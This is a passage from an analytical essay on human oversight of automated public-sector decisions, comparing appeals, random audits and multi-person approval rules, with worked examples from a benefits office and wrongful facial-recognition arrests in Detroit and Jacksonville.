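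An experiment in a setting closer to Joan's office had a different result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three studies in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, though this doesn't show that they resisted bad advice. The last study followed a national scandal over an algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants warier than usual.

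None of these experiments tested appeals. An appeal reviewer knows that somebody disputes the output and usually has a document that the software didn't use. She ought to do better than a radiologist reading a scan with the software's suggestion beside it. The results apply more directly to routine sign-offs, such as the one on Paul's refusal, or the reviews at Uber that a Dutch appeal court found to be little more than symbolic.

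The EU's AI Act requires providers, its term for developers, to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this is enough. The duty falls on the developer, but some causes of the bias lie with the deployer, which sets the reviewers' working conditions. It would also be hard to prove in court that a reviewer had been biased, since many decisions have no agreed right answer to compare with the reviewer's. The Pakistani doctors' course is another reason for doubt.

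A deployer can test how well its reviewers catch wrong decisions. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast such tests with checklists, which take few resources but may certify oversight that doesn't work. They note that the tests take substantial resources and that results from one setting may not carry over to another. For Joan's office, a test is fairly simple because the office can settle most disputes with payslips. It could put 100 old flags it knows were wrong and 100 it knows were right into the caseworkers' normal queue. The test needs both kinds because a caseworker who cleared everybody would get a perfect score on the wrong flags alone. Sterz and colleagues note that people also override accurate outputs when they trust the system too little or themselves too much.

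If caseworkers cleared 40% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, checking all 29,600 flags before any payment stopped would spare 3,920 people a wrong stop, more than four times as many as the appeals did. It would also wrongly clear 1,980 people who had been overpaid, and at 15 minutes a file it would take 7,400 hours. So a mediocre reviewer who sees every file can correct more wrong decisions than a good one who sees only appeals. The 40% is optimistic for errors like Joan's, where the caseworker has no payslips.

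### Does a right of appeal make decisions seem fairer?

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, described loan decisions to 267 people and varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision, and whether the applicant could contest it. People rated the procedure as fairer when the applicant could contest the decision, and they thought the lender had informed the applicant better when it gave an explanation. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

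*What's the Appeal?* (2022), by Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, found that people choosing between kinds of review preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They rated human review with participation as the fairest. People may care little about having a stranger somewhere in a lender's process but a good deal about having someone who will listen to them. When asked what made a review fair, participants mentioned dignity, being properly understood and the likelihood of getting the result they wanted.

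Neither study measured whether review made decisions more accurate. One office could phone everybody who appeals, listen patiently and reverse 20% of its wrong flags. Another could check uploaded payslips by computer, send a form letter and reverse 90%. People reading descriptions of the two procedures might well prefer the first, because the descriptions wouldn't show which decisions were right, but Joan would prefer the second once she knew the figures.

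Perceived fairness affects correction because people who expect nobody to listen don't appeal, so an office with a reputation for fair reviews may hear about more of its mistakes. But a deployer can also gain that reputation by making its reviews friendlier without reversing more decisions.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green (2022) argues that human oversight can do harm by making bad systems acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee or correct government algorithms. Green holds that people are mostly unable to do this, because they defer to wrong outputs and override right ones. He argues that the requirement still reassures people, so an agency can adopt a flawed system on the grounds that "a human makes the final decision", and that when the system hurts someone, the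 blame falls on the official who signed the decision rather than on the people who chose the system.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would therefore require it to justify using one for that decision at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review and approval.

Sterz and colleagues call the research on oversight mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors. They also describe a design in which the software produces a set of possible answers that very probably contains the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software decides by itself. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, this was more accurate than letting the person choose freely. This design would not help Joan, because the software would treat her wage record as clear and decide her case without asking a person.

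The political half of this criticism is harder to test because it depends on what the agency would have done without the reviewer. If Joan's city council approved automatic stops only because it was promised that caseworkers could override them, a weak override did real damage. If the council would have approved the stops anyway, even a weak override helps a few people. Appeals are open to the same criticism. An insurer that reverses 80% of appealed denials can call its appeals process an effective safeguard, even though about nine in ten denials stand because most are never appealed.

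### Random audits or individual appeals?

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, has long studied how agencies with large caseloads can check the quality of their decisions. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, opposes rules that require the same procedural rights for every use of AI in benefits. It relies on *Mathews*, which made the amount of process depend on the risk. A tool that turns scanned forms into text doesn't need the safeguards of one that denies claims. If many people opted out of the scanner, the agency would have to run two systems and everybody would wait longer. The paper also points out that the human system does badly, with nearly half of the denials of SNAP food assistance in 2022 either wrong or lacking proper notice.

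For monitoring, they recommend that agencies regularly have people check a random sample of the software's outputs for correctness and fairness. They call this a "human alongside the loop", and its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on anybody complaining. They don't count how many errors audits and appeals each correct, but the case for audits is easy to put into numbers.

Suppose the office audits 1,000 of its 29,600 flags at random and phones each recipient for payslips. It will find about 331 wrong flags. Suppose also that a fifth of all wrong flags, 1,960 of them, come from one payroll company's file that lists some wages twice. About 66 of the 331 will come from that file, enough for the auditors to notice the pattern. If the office then corrects every wrong flag from the file, it will have fixed 2,225 errors in total, compared with 882 through appeals, and with fewer reviews.

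Nearly all of that gain comes from the office acting on what it found. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person whose approval a decision needs from one who can only intervene in a process that otherwise runs by itself. Someone who reviews logs every week is the second kind, and changes how the system will behave later but not the decisions already in force. If the office only adjusts its software after the audit, next year's recipients benefit but the 1,960 people still owe money.

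*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied a review programme at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. For nearly 15 years, the board sent a random 5–10% of draft decisions to a team of lawyers, who could point out legal errors before judges issued the decisions. Using data on almost 600,000 cases, the paper found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the board. Ho and colleagues think this is because the programme was meant to produce a high accuracy score, which gave the board a reason not to look hard for errors. The same could easily happen when a deployer designs, runs and reports an audit of its own performance.

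An appeal also obliges someone to deal with Joan's evidence and give her reasons, which she can take to a tribunal. An audit has only a 3.4% chance of including her, and if it doesn't, the office owes her no answer, however strong her case is. People who value the protections of an appeal will not accept a lower overall error rate instead, and due process doesn't allow government to replace them with one.

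Appellants also know things that the files don't contain, as Joan did, so the 13% that the inspector general's reviewers found from files alone may be too low. An appellant may also argue that a rule is wrong, while an auditor checks decisions against the existing rules.

If there were money for only appeals or an audit, I would pay for the appeals, because the office owes them to people it has already harmed. But a useful audit can be small and cheap. Phoning 200 people who didn't appeal would give the office a fair idea of how many wrong decisions its appeals are missing, which appeal statistics can't show.

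### Appeals written by AI

Software might help most at the stage where three-quarters of the people in Joan's table drop out. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas refused several times to approve a liver transplant for Amy Smith, a teacher in Kentucky with a rare bile duct cancer. According to the Los Angeles Times, she got it approved with the help of Claimable, a company that uses AI to help write appeal letters, and received her new liver in May 2026. She might have won with an ordinary letter, as many people who appeal without AI do.

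There is better evidence that people use language models to complain. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by late 2024 models had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints about financial companies to a US federal agency. Use was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees, which is a hopeful sign for access to the complaints process. But the study looked at the wording of submitted complaints, so it doesn't show whether people would have complained without a model.

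So far, the concern that AI-written appeals will overload reviewers rests mostly on arithmetic. Suppose an office receives 50 appeals a week and can decide 60. If easier letter-writing doubles the number to 100, the backlog grows by 40 a week, and after a year 2,080 people are waiting, which is about 35 weeks of work. Some will be people like Joan who would never have written before. Others will have weak cases but excellent letters, so reviewers will no longer be able to treat a careful letter as a sign of a serious grievance.

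Who bears the delay depends on what happens by default when a review is late. Under the rule proposed earlier, a flag lapses if the reviewer misses her deadline, so the office would bear the consequences of its own backlog and have a reason to hire reviewers or raise fewer flags. Without that rule, a flood of appeals would hurt the people who most need a quick answer. A fee would reduce the number of appeals, but it would deter the poorest recipients first. The office would do better to ask for the document that settles the matter. A form that asks Joan for three payslips would help her more than two eloquent pages on due process, and a reviewer can check the payslips in five minutes whoever wrote the letter that came with them.

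## What do multi-party approval proposals require, and when do extra approvers help?

If a caseworker at Joan's office checked every flag and cleared 40% of the wrong ones, 5,880 people would still lose a payment by mistake. The obvious remedy is to require a second person to agree before a flag takes effect. Banks and armed forces have used two-person rules for decades, though mostly to guard against dishonesty.

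Under dual control, a bank divides a sensitive task so that no employee can finish it alone. For example, two people each know half of the vault's combination, or one clerk enters a large payment and another releases it. The US military has a similar two-person rule for nuclear weapons: nobody may be alone with one, and each person present must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Such rules work well against theft and sabotage, because a thief or saboteur needs an accomplice and an honest colleague will usually recognise what he is doing.

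Extra approvers help less when they would all make the same mistake. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders on behalf of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the transfer. According to the trial court, all three had misunderstood the same settings in the payment software, so none of them noticed the error. Two caseworkers who both misread $3,600 as one month's pay would also miss their mistake.

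### Recent proposals

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes an approval for AI systems modelled on the certificate an aircraft needs before it may fly. Under this proposal, a system gets a score from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions: risk, alignment (how well its behaviour fits the intended goals and rules), externality (its effects on third parties), control (whether people can override or stop it) and auditability. Each jurisdiction sets minimum scores for each use, and a system that falls below any one of them may not operate.

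Suppose the software at Joan's office scored 85 on risk, 80 on alignment, 75 on externality and 90 on auditability, but only 40 on control because caseworkers cannot cancel a flag. If the minimum were 60 on every dimension, the office could not use the software, even though its average score would be 74. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of the score's margin of error must also meet the minimum, so a control score of 65, give or take 8, would fail too.

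However, the proposal allows a weighted average for "low-risk administrative deployments". A city could easily describe stopping overpayments as administrative, and an average of 74 might then be enough. This gives whoever classifies the use more power than whoever calculates the scores. The paper also defines risk as expected harm and externality as the size of the effects on others, yet requires a high score on both. Taken literally, this would reject a system for doing too little harm, so those two scales would have to be reversed.

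The scheme involves several parties mainly after approval. Regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators could each end a system's authorisation, and Saparning expects insurers to be the strongest enforcers because a deployer without a valid certificate would lose its insurance. That might work for hospitals, where one error can cost millions. An insurer has much less reason to care about Joan's $900, particularly if few people in her position sue. Saparning reports no trial of the scheme.

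*The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) applies a similar all-or-nothing rule, called "Right-to-Act", to individual decisions. Each decision has a list of required conditions. If any condition fails, the software does not act, and the decision waits, goes to a person or leads to a request for information. In Lavi's hypothetical example, software proposes to disable a user's account because of repeated flags, a resemblance to known abuse, high model confidence and past suspicious activity. A points system would add these up and disable the account. Lavi's rule would block this because nobody has checked the context, such as whether someone had hacked the user's device.

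Lavi proves that a points system can approve a decision that fails a required condition, but whether this can happen depends on the pass mark. If five conditions earn one point each, a pass mark of five is the same as requiring all of them, while a pass mark of four allows one failure. The harder problem is choosing the conditions, which Lavi leaves to each field. The condition "The wage record has no blank months" would have protected Joan, but someone would have had to think of it first. Lavi also doesn't specify who judges whether a condition holds. If the software checks every condition itself, the rule doesn't involve a second party.

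Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, use social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to ask how people who disagree could choose such conditions together. In their approach, before anyone builds a system, the people it would affect vote on what to measure and what limits the system must meet.

They suggest picking the measures with voting methods that choose several winners and give minorities a fair share of them. Suppose 60 taxpayer delegates want to track money recovered and cost per case, while 40 recipient delegates want to track wrong stops and waiting times. If the two most popular measures win, the taxpayers choose both, whereas a proportional method would give each group one.

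They suggest setting the limits with methods based on the median. If five groups propose that at most 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 50% of stopped payments may be mistakes, the median is 10%. If the last group exaggerated and asked for 100%, the median would stay at 10%, but the average would rise from 16.2% to 26.2%. A median gives no group a veto, though, so the group that proposed 1% has to accept 10%.

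Bachmann and colleagues note that nobody has worked out how to choose measures and limits in one vote. Recipients might give up the measure of waiting times in return for a very strict limit on wrong stops, but a procedure that settles the measures first prevents that trade. Bachmann and colleagues would also require a separate authorisation for each use. They tested none of this on real groups.

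Other researchers study unanimity, which does give everyone a veto. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, assume that each approver has a private minimum standard and answers only yes or no to each proposal. If no single option satisfies everybody, a mixture might. One of their numerical examples fits Joan's office if we supply the labels:

| Option | Finance department (needs 0.6) | Legal department (needs 0.7) | Recipients' group (needs 0.3) |
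|---|---|---|---|
| Stop payments automatically | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Have a caseworker check first | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Write to the recipient first | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mix the three: 25%, 60%, 15% | 0.64 | 0.725 | 0.32 |

Each option on its own falls short for at least one party, but the mixture is acceptable to all three. Under it, a quarter of flagged recipients, chosen by lot, would have their payments stopped automatically. The recipients' group accepted this on average, but someone whose payments were stopped could reasonably ask why the next person got a letter instead. Mixtures suit choices such as how to split traffic between two models better than choices about who gets a safeguard.

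Sometimes no mixture works either. If two approvers each insist that their own favourite handle at least 60% of cases, no mixture of the existing options can satisfy both, so the office has to design a new one. Choo and colleagues also prove that the number of questions needed to find an acceptable choice, or to be sure that none exists, grows at least in proportion to the number of approvers.

| Proposal | Who approves | What they check | Does one refusal block? | What has been tested |
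|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saparning | A certifying authority; regulators, insurers and operators can withdraw approval | Five scores for one system in one use | Yes, except where a weighted average applies | Nothing |
| Lavi | Not specified | Required conditions for each decision | Yes, one failed condition blocks | A proof and one hypothetical case |
| Bachmann and colleagues | Affected groups, by vote | Measures and limits for one use | No, a group can lose the vote | Nothing |
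| Choo and colleagues | Every stakeholder | Whether a proposal meets their own standard | Yes | Mathematical proofs only |

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

None of these papers estimates how many errors an extra approver would catch, but for case approvals a rough estimate needs only a few numbers. Suppose a system that identifies people produces 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong, and each reviewer misses 20% of the wrong ones. One reviewer lets 20 wrong matches through. If two reviewers must both confirm a match and their mistakes are independent, the second misses 20% of those 20, so 4 get through.

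Real reviewers tend to stumble over the same cases. Call the chance of missing a wrong match *m* and the correlation between the two reviewers' misses *ρ*, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Once one reviewer has missed a wrong match, the other's chance of missing it rises from *m* to *m* + *ρ*(1 − *m*). Multiplying by *m* gives the chance that both miss it:

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

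If *m* is 0.2 and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that the second reviewer misses a wrong match the first one missed rises from 20% to 60%, and 12 wrong matches get through.

Reviewers also reject correct matches. If each reviewer rejects 5% of the 900 correct ones, a single reviewer rejects 45. Requiring two independent reviewers to confirm each match raises that to about 88, because either can block a match.

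| Arrangement | Wrong matches passed, of 100 | Correct matches lost, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 45 |
| Two independent reviewers, both must confirm | 4 | 88 |
| Two reviewers with correlation 0.5, both must confirm | 12 | 66 |
| Three independent reviewers, all must confirm | 1 | 128 |
| Two independent reviewers, with new evidence to settle disagreements | 7 | 11 |

Adding an independent second reviewer stops 16 more wrong matches but loses 43 more correct ones. Adding a third stops only 3 more wrong matches and loses another 41 correct ones. Whether the extra reviewers are worthwhile depends on the decision. If a wrong match leads to an arrest, losing 43 correct matches to prevent 16 wrong ones may be justified, provided the police have other ways to find those suspects. If people need a match to collect a pension, each correct match lost leaves a pensioner without money.

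The last row of the table assumes that when the two reviewers disagree, somebody looks for new evidence and settles the matter correctly nine times in ten. At Joan's office, that would mean a phone call about payslips. This arrangement passes fewer wrong matches than a single reviewer and also loses fewer correct ones, because the office finds out more whenever the reviewers disagree. It requires both reviewers to look at all 1,000 matches, and the office would have to make about 118 extra enquiries, one for each disagreement.

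Improving the first reviewer can also help more than adding a second. A reviewer who missed 10% of wrong matches would let 10 of 100 through on her own, while the two correlated reviewers would let 12 through. The office might do more good by spending the second salary on better records and more time for one reviewer.

### What independent second examiners catch

The best figures on how often two people make the same mistake come from fingerprint examiners. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), 169 examiners compared prints like those from crime scenes with known prints. They wrongly declared a match only six times, about 0.1% of the time, but missed about 7.5% of the real matches. Several examiners judged the same pairs, so the researchers could check whether a second examiner would have repeated each error. According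 to *False positives rare from fingerprint examiners* (2011), the other participants caught all six false matches and most of the missed matches.

Six errors are too few to show that two examiners will never mistake the same look-alike for a match. Software that searches millions of prints is also good at finding look-alikes. A newer test, in 2022, used known prints from searches of an FBI database. It sent 100 pairs to each of 156 examiners (To and Cuellar, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, 2026). *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reported that the rate of wrong identifications was again well below 1%.

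There is more evidence on missed matches. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, a follow-up to the 2011 study, showed examiners the same pairs again months later. They had missed 8.8% of real matches on the first test, and they repeated about 30% of those misses. The researchers estimated that a different examiner, unaware of the first result, would repeat only 19%. In the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. At that level, two reviewers would pass about 6 of the 100 wrong matches, close to the 4 that full independence would give. This estimate applies a correlation from examiners who missed real matches to reviewers who confirm false ones.

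Part of the benefit came from differences in skill. A few examiners made a disproportionate share of the misses, so a randomly chosen checker was usually more skilled than they were. A laboratory that always paired the same two weak examiners would lose much of this benefit.

Researchers have also pooled the judgments of people who compare faces. *Crowd Effects in Unfamiliar Face Matching* (White, Burton and colleagues, 2013) found that the average answer of a group of volunteers was more accurate than a typical individual's. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), professional examiners rated how sure they were that two photographs showed the same person. Averaging several examiners' ratings was substantially more accurate than relying on one, and it helped most with the weaker examiners.

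Averaging two examiners' scores can give a different result from requiring both to confirm a match. On a scale from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person), scores of +3 and −1 average +1, which is a cautious match, but the −1 would block the match if both examiners had to confirm it. Averaging takes into account how sure each examiner was, but a high average can hide a justified doubt. If the examiner who answered −1 has noticed a scar that appears in only one photograph, her reason should count for more than her score.

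Phillips and colleagues also found that one examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined, presumably because people and software make mistakes on different faces. But if the software proposed the match, it can't also count as a second opinion, and a reviewer who confirms the match is the first independent check.

### When the second reviewer knows the first answer

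The fingerprint results come from second examiners who didn't know what the first had decided. The US Department of Justice defines verification in fingerprint work as the "independent application" of the method by another qualified examiner, but forensic practitioners sometimes call a check independent even when the second examiner already knows the first result.

In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026), Scurich and Albright found only one empirical study of verification in firearms work, where examiners decide whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases. In that study, the odds of a disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. If informed examiners disagreed in 2 of 100 cases, for example, uninformed ones would disagree in about 9. The study used real casework in which nobody knew the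 true answers, so some of the extra disagreements may have been new errors. Even so, informed examiners disagreed so much less often that they can't be catching many mistakes.

The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher status than the second, for instance because the first was allowed to testify in court. According to Forensic Resources' summary of the study, higher-status examiners also had a large influence on the outcome when two examiners discussed a case.

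Scurich and Albright also discuss a 2023 test in which laboratories compared four bullets with one from a known gun. That gun had fired none of the four. On the three difficult bullets, examiners declared a match 19% of the time. One examiner who made this mistake had asked a qualified colleague to verify the conclusion. The colleague already knew what the examiner had concluded and agreed without further discussion.

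At the Rhode Island state crime laboratory in 2024, three examiners declared a match between cartridge cases that could not have come from the same gun because basic features of the marks differed. The later examiners knew the first result, according to *Firearm Forensics Is Still Troubled by Systemic Failure*, an opinion article by Scurich in Scientific American. He also cites a prominent examiner who testified in 2023 that in more than 50 years he had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first. Either the first examiners were remarkably accurate or the second examinations did little to catch errors. Scurich is a critic of the field and has testified in court on the subject, but the rarity of disagreement is consistent with the casework study.

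Removing a name from a form isn't enough to keep the first result secret. If a second reviewer receives only the matches the first reviewer confirmed, she knows the first answer every time, even if the file doesn't mention it. In the example of 1,000 matches, the first reviewer confirms 875 and rejects 125. Sending the second reviewer all 1,000 in random order hides the first answer and adds about 14% to her work.

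### Shared evidence and the freedom to refuse

Two reviewers who haven't seen each other's answers can still make the same mistake if they start from the same misleading material. In the 2023 bullet test, some examiners assumed that at least one of the bullets had to match. Hiding their answers from one another would not have corrected that shared assumption. A police lead from the US ballistics database can create a similar expectation, because it comes with instructions for an examiner to confirm it.

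Software can mislead two people in the same way. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the ranked list of candidates from a fingerprint search before showing it to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. Two examiners with the same list would both give the top print extra attention, so an office could shuffle the list separately for each.

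For Joan's office, different evidence would help much more than secrecy. The first caseworker fails to clear 5,880 wrong flags. Suppose a second caseworker has the same screen and the correlation between their misses is 0.8, which is plausible because neither can see a payslip. She would miss 92% of those flags and clear only about 470. If she instead phoned each recipient to ask for payslips, and this settled three-quarters of the cases, she would clear 4,410. So the second approver should have a different job from the first, such as contacting the person or asking the employer for dates.

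The second approver must also be able to refuse. Every approver can in principle, but refusing is often harder than agreeing. A caseworker who signs is done with the file, while one who refuses may have to write a memo, explain herself to a senior colleague and miss her daily target. An office could require equally long reasons for both answers and make sure that the second approver doesn't work for the first. It could also publish how often second approvers refuse. A rate near zero is a warning sign, although the rate would also be low if the first reviewer were very good.

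A deployer can measure this directly. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center has slipped mock firearms cases into examiners' ordinary work since December 2015. By June 2021, examiners had reported 570 determinations in 51 of these cases, and none was unsatisfactory. But in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer, they answered "inconclusive". An approval gate therefore needs a rule for when an approver can't tell. At Joan's office, "can't tell" should mean that the payment continues. If an office gave the same mock cases to both of its reviewers, it could also work out how often they miss the same ones.

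### Diffused responsibility and delay

When two people sign, each may work less carefully because the other is there to catch mistakes. In the example, if two independent reviewers' miss rates each rose from 20% to 45%, together they would do no better than one careful reviewer. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, a rise to 31% would cancel the benefit.

Diffused responsibility also makes it harder to find out what went wrong. If three officials approved the stop on Joan's payment, each can truthfully say that two others agreed. Green's worry that a human signature shifts blame away from the people who chose the system applies more strongly to several signatures, because the office can also claim that the procedure was thorough. One remedy is to have each approver sign a specific statement. One caseworker would confirm that the wage record is complete, and another that somebody asked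 the recipient about it, which neither could honestly have done in Joan's case.

Requiring several approvers also slows decisions, even if they all work at once. If each of five approvers answers within a week 90% of the time, all five will do so only 59% of the time. At Joan's office, having a second caseworker repeat the 15-minute check of every flag would take another 7,400 hours.

Waiting for a second approval can hurt either the office or the applicant, depending on the decision. If two people must agree before the office stops a payment, Joan keeps receiving her rent money while they decide, and the office risks paying someone who doesn't qualify. If two people must agree before it starts or restores a payment, the applicant waits without money. The office could therefore require two approvals to stop a benefit and only one to restore it.

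The same reasoning applies to system approvals. If an insurer, a regulator and a recipients' group must all agree to every change, the office may take months to release a corrected version that recognises bunched pay, while the old version keeps stopping payments. A veto over new uses should come with a quick way to suspend existing ones. Saparning's proposal partly provides this, since any of several bodies could withdraw a certificate, but none represents people like Joan. The office could require all approvers to agree before it starts stopping payments automatically, let any one of them suspend the automatic stops, and let its own staff make corrections that reduce the number of stops, subject to a later check.

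## How well do two-person checks work when software identifies people?

EU lawmakers have written a two-person rule for one kind of automated output, matches that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Police in Detroit, New York and Britain already have similar rules, so there is some experience to judge it by.

### Searching for a stranger and confirming a claim

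Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and measures how similar two such lists are. It reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* distinguishes two uses. In a one-to-one check, the software compares a face with one stored image, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Police mostly use one-to-many searches, in which the software compares a face with images of many known people and suggests possible matches.

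Searching a database is riskier than checking one face against another because every comparison is another chance for a mistake. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. Someone who tries to unlock a stranger's phone with his own face has a one in a million chance of success. If police search a million arrest photographs for a man who isn't among them, the search has a 63% chance of returning at least one innocent person.

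| | One-to-many search | One-to-one check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who is this? | Is this the person she claims to be? |
| Main danger for an innocent person | The software picks him out as somebody else | The software rejects her as an impostor |
| When the person finds out | Perhaps only when police arrest him | Usually at once |
| Most useful protection | Approval before anyone acts | A quick way to challenge the result |

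Detroit's public schools use software to compare visitors' faces with their identity documents. A spokesperson for the schools said this avoids false identification because the software doesn't search a national database, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. This does mean the software can't confuse a visitor with a wanted stranger, but it can still wrongly fail to match a visitor to their own driving licence.

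### The EU's two-person rule

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, a deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority. If a stadium lawfully used cameras to look for banned fans, two members of staff would each have to confirm an alert before anyone removed the fan.

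Two-person verification can be weak even when a deployer follows this rule. According to the Act's preamble, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log both confirmations automatically. The article doesn't require the deployer to hide the first person's answer from the second, and the firearms examiners in the previous section rarely disagreed with a colleague whose conclusion they already knew. A stadium could have a second employee click "confirm" three seconds after the first, although an inspector could see the short gap in the logs and ask about it.

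The article doesn't cover one-to-one checks, because the Act's list of high-risk uses excludes software whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. It also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses where EU or national lawmakers consider the two-person requirement disproportionate. A police chief can't waive the requirement, but a parliament could waive it for every police search in the country. The requirement would then not apply where a mistake can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Like the Act's other duties for listed high-risk uses, it does not take effect until 2 December 2027.

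The Act has another protection that lawmakers cannot waive as disproportionate. When police search recorded images, they may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the software's output. The strength of this protection depends largely on how courts read "solely", as it does under Article 22 of the GDPR. It would add little if two officers' signatures were enough to satisfy the rule, but it would protect people more than the two-person rule does if police needed evidence from another source.

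### What a judge approves before live use

The Act treats live identification in public places more strictly. Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using it except to find missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must also pass its own law to permit any of these uses.

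Police then need a court or an independent administrative authority to authorise each use, and its decision binds them. The authority must find, on objective evidence, that the use is necessary and proportionate, including in its duration, location and targets. In urgent cases, police can start without authorisation and apply for it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data and results.

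Suppose a judge lets police use facial recognition cameras at a railway station for one evening to look for a kidnapped girl. The software raises a false alert for one face in 10,000. If 50,000 people pass through, the police can expect five false alerts and at most one correct one. The judge has decided that the search is justified, but she can't know in advance which alert will be right. Officers at the station have to work that out in minutes, and the two-person rule is meant for them.

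For recorded footage, the Act requires judicial or administrative authorisation for a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, either beforehand or within 48 hours. However, police don't need it to initially identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the crime. A detective trying to identify someone in a still from a shop's security camera, as in the Detroit case, could therefore search without authorisation.

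### Three signatures in Detroit

In October 2018, a man stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched for his face with a dim still from the security video, and the software listed an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams ninth among its candidates. An examiner chose him as the lead. Detroit police then showed a photo lineup to a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft, and she picked Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

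Detroit adopted its first facial recognition policy in 2019, after the search but before the arrest. The policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, and it treated a match as a lead, which could not by itself justify an arrest. The department's procedure also came to require sign-off on each lead from the examiner who found it, another examiner and a supervisor.

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking and held her for 11 hours. Facial recognition software had linked a woman on security video to a 2015 police photograph of Woodruff. The robbery victim then picked Woodruff's picture from a lineup, although nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. Prosecutors dropped the charges about a month later.

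The two examiners and the supervisor could not have discovered that Woodruff was innocent, because they had to judge whether two images showed similar faces, and she may well have looked like the woman on the video. An officer who had visited Woodruff before seeking a warrant would have seen that she was heavily pregnant, and could have asked the victim about it.

### How a false match taints a photo lineup

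Woodruff's lineup was not an independent check on the match, even though the victim had been at the robbery, because the software had already chosen Woodruff for her resemblance to the woman on the video. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made this argument in a lawsuit against the city of Jacksonville Beach, Florida, quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail*. Even when the match is false, the software is designed to return someone who resembles the culprit. Police then place this suspect's photograph among "fillers", pictures of people known to be innocent, whom they choose because they resemble the suspect. The suspect is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than the fillers do.

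Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a witness shown six photographs picks the robber 60% of the time when the robber's photograph is included. If police suspected an innocent man for an unrelated reason, such as a false tip, the witness would pick him no more often than any filler, or at most one time in six. A pick would then be at least 3.6 times as likely if the suspect were guilty as if he were innocent. If software had found the innocent man by his face, the witness might pick him half the time, and a pick would be only 1.2 times as likely if the suspect were guilty. A detective who thought guilt and innocence equally likely before the lineup should raise the probability of guilt to at least 78% in the first case, but only to 55% in the second.

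More witnesses may not help much either. In 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a stolen car from someone he met in a supermarket car park. Software rated Jalil Richardson an "85 percent match" for the seller. Such a score measures how similar two faces are, not the probability that Richardson was the seller. Investigators showed a photo lineup to the buyer and his brother. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 33 days in jail in Charlotte and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

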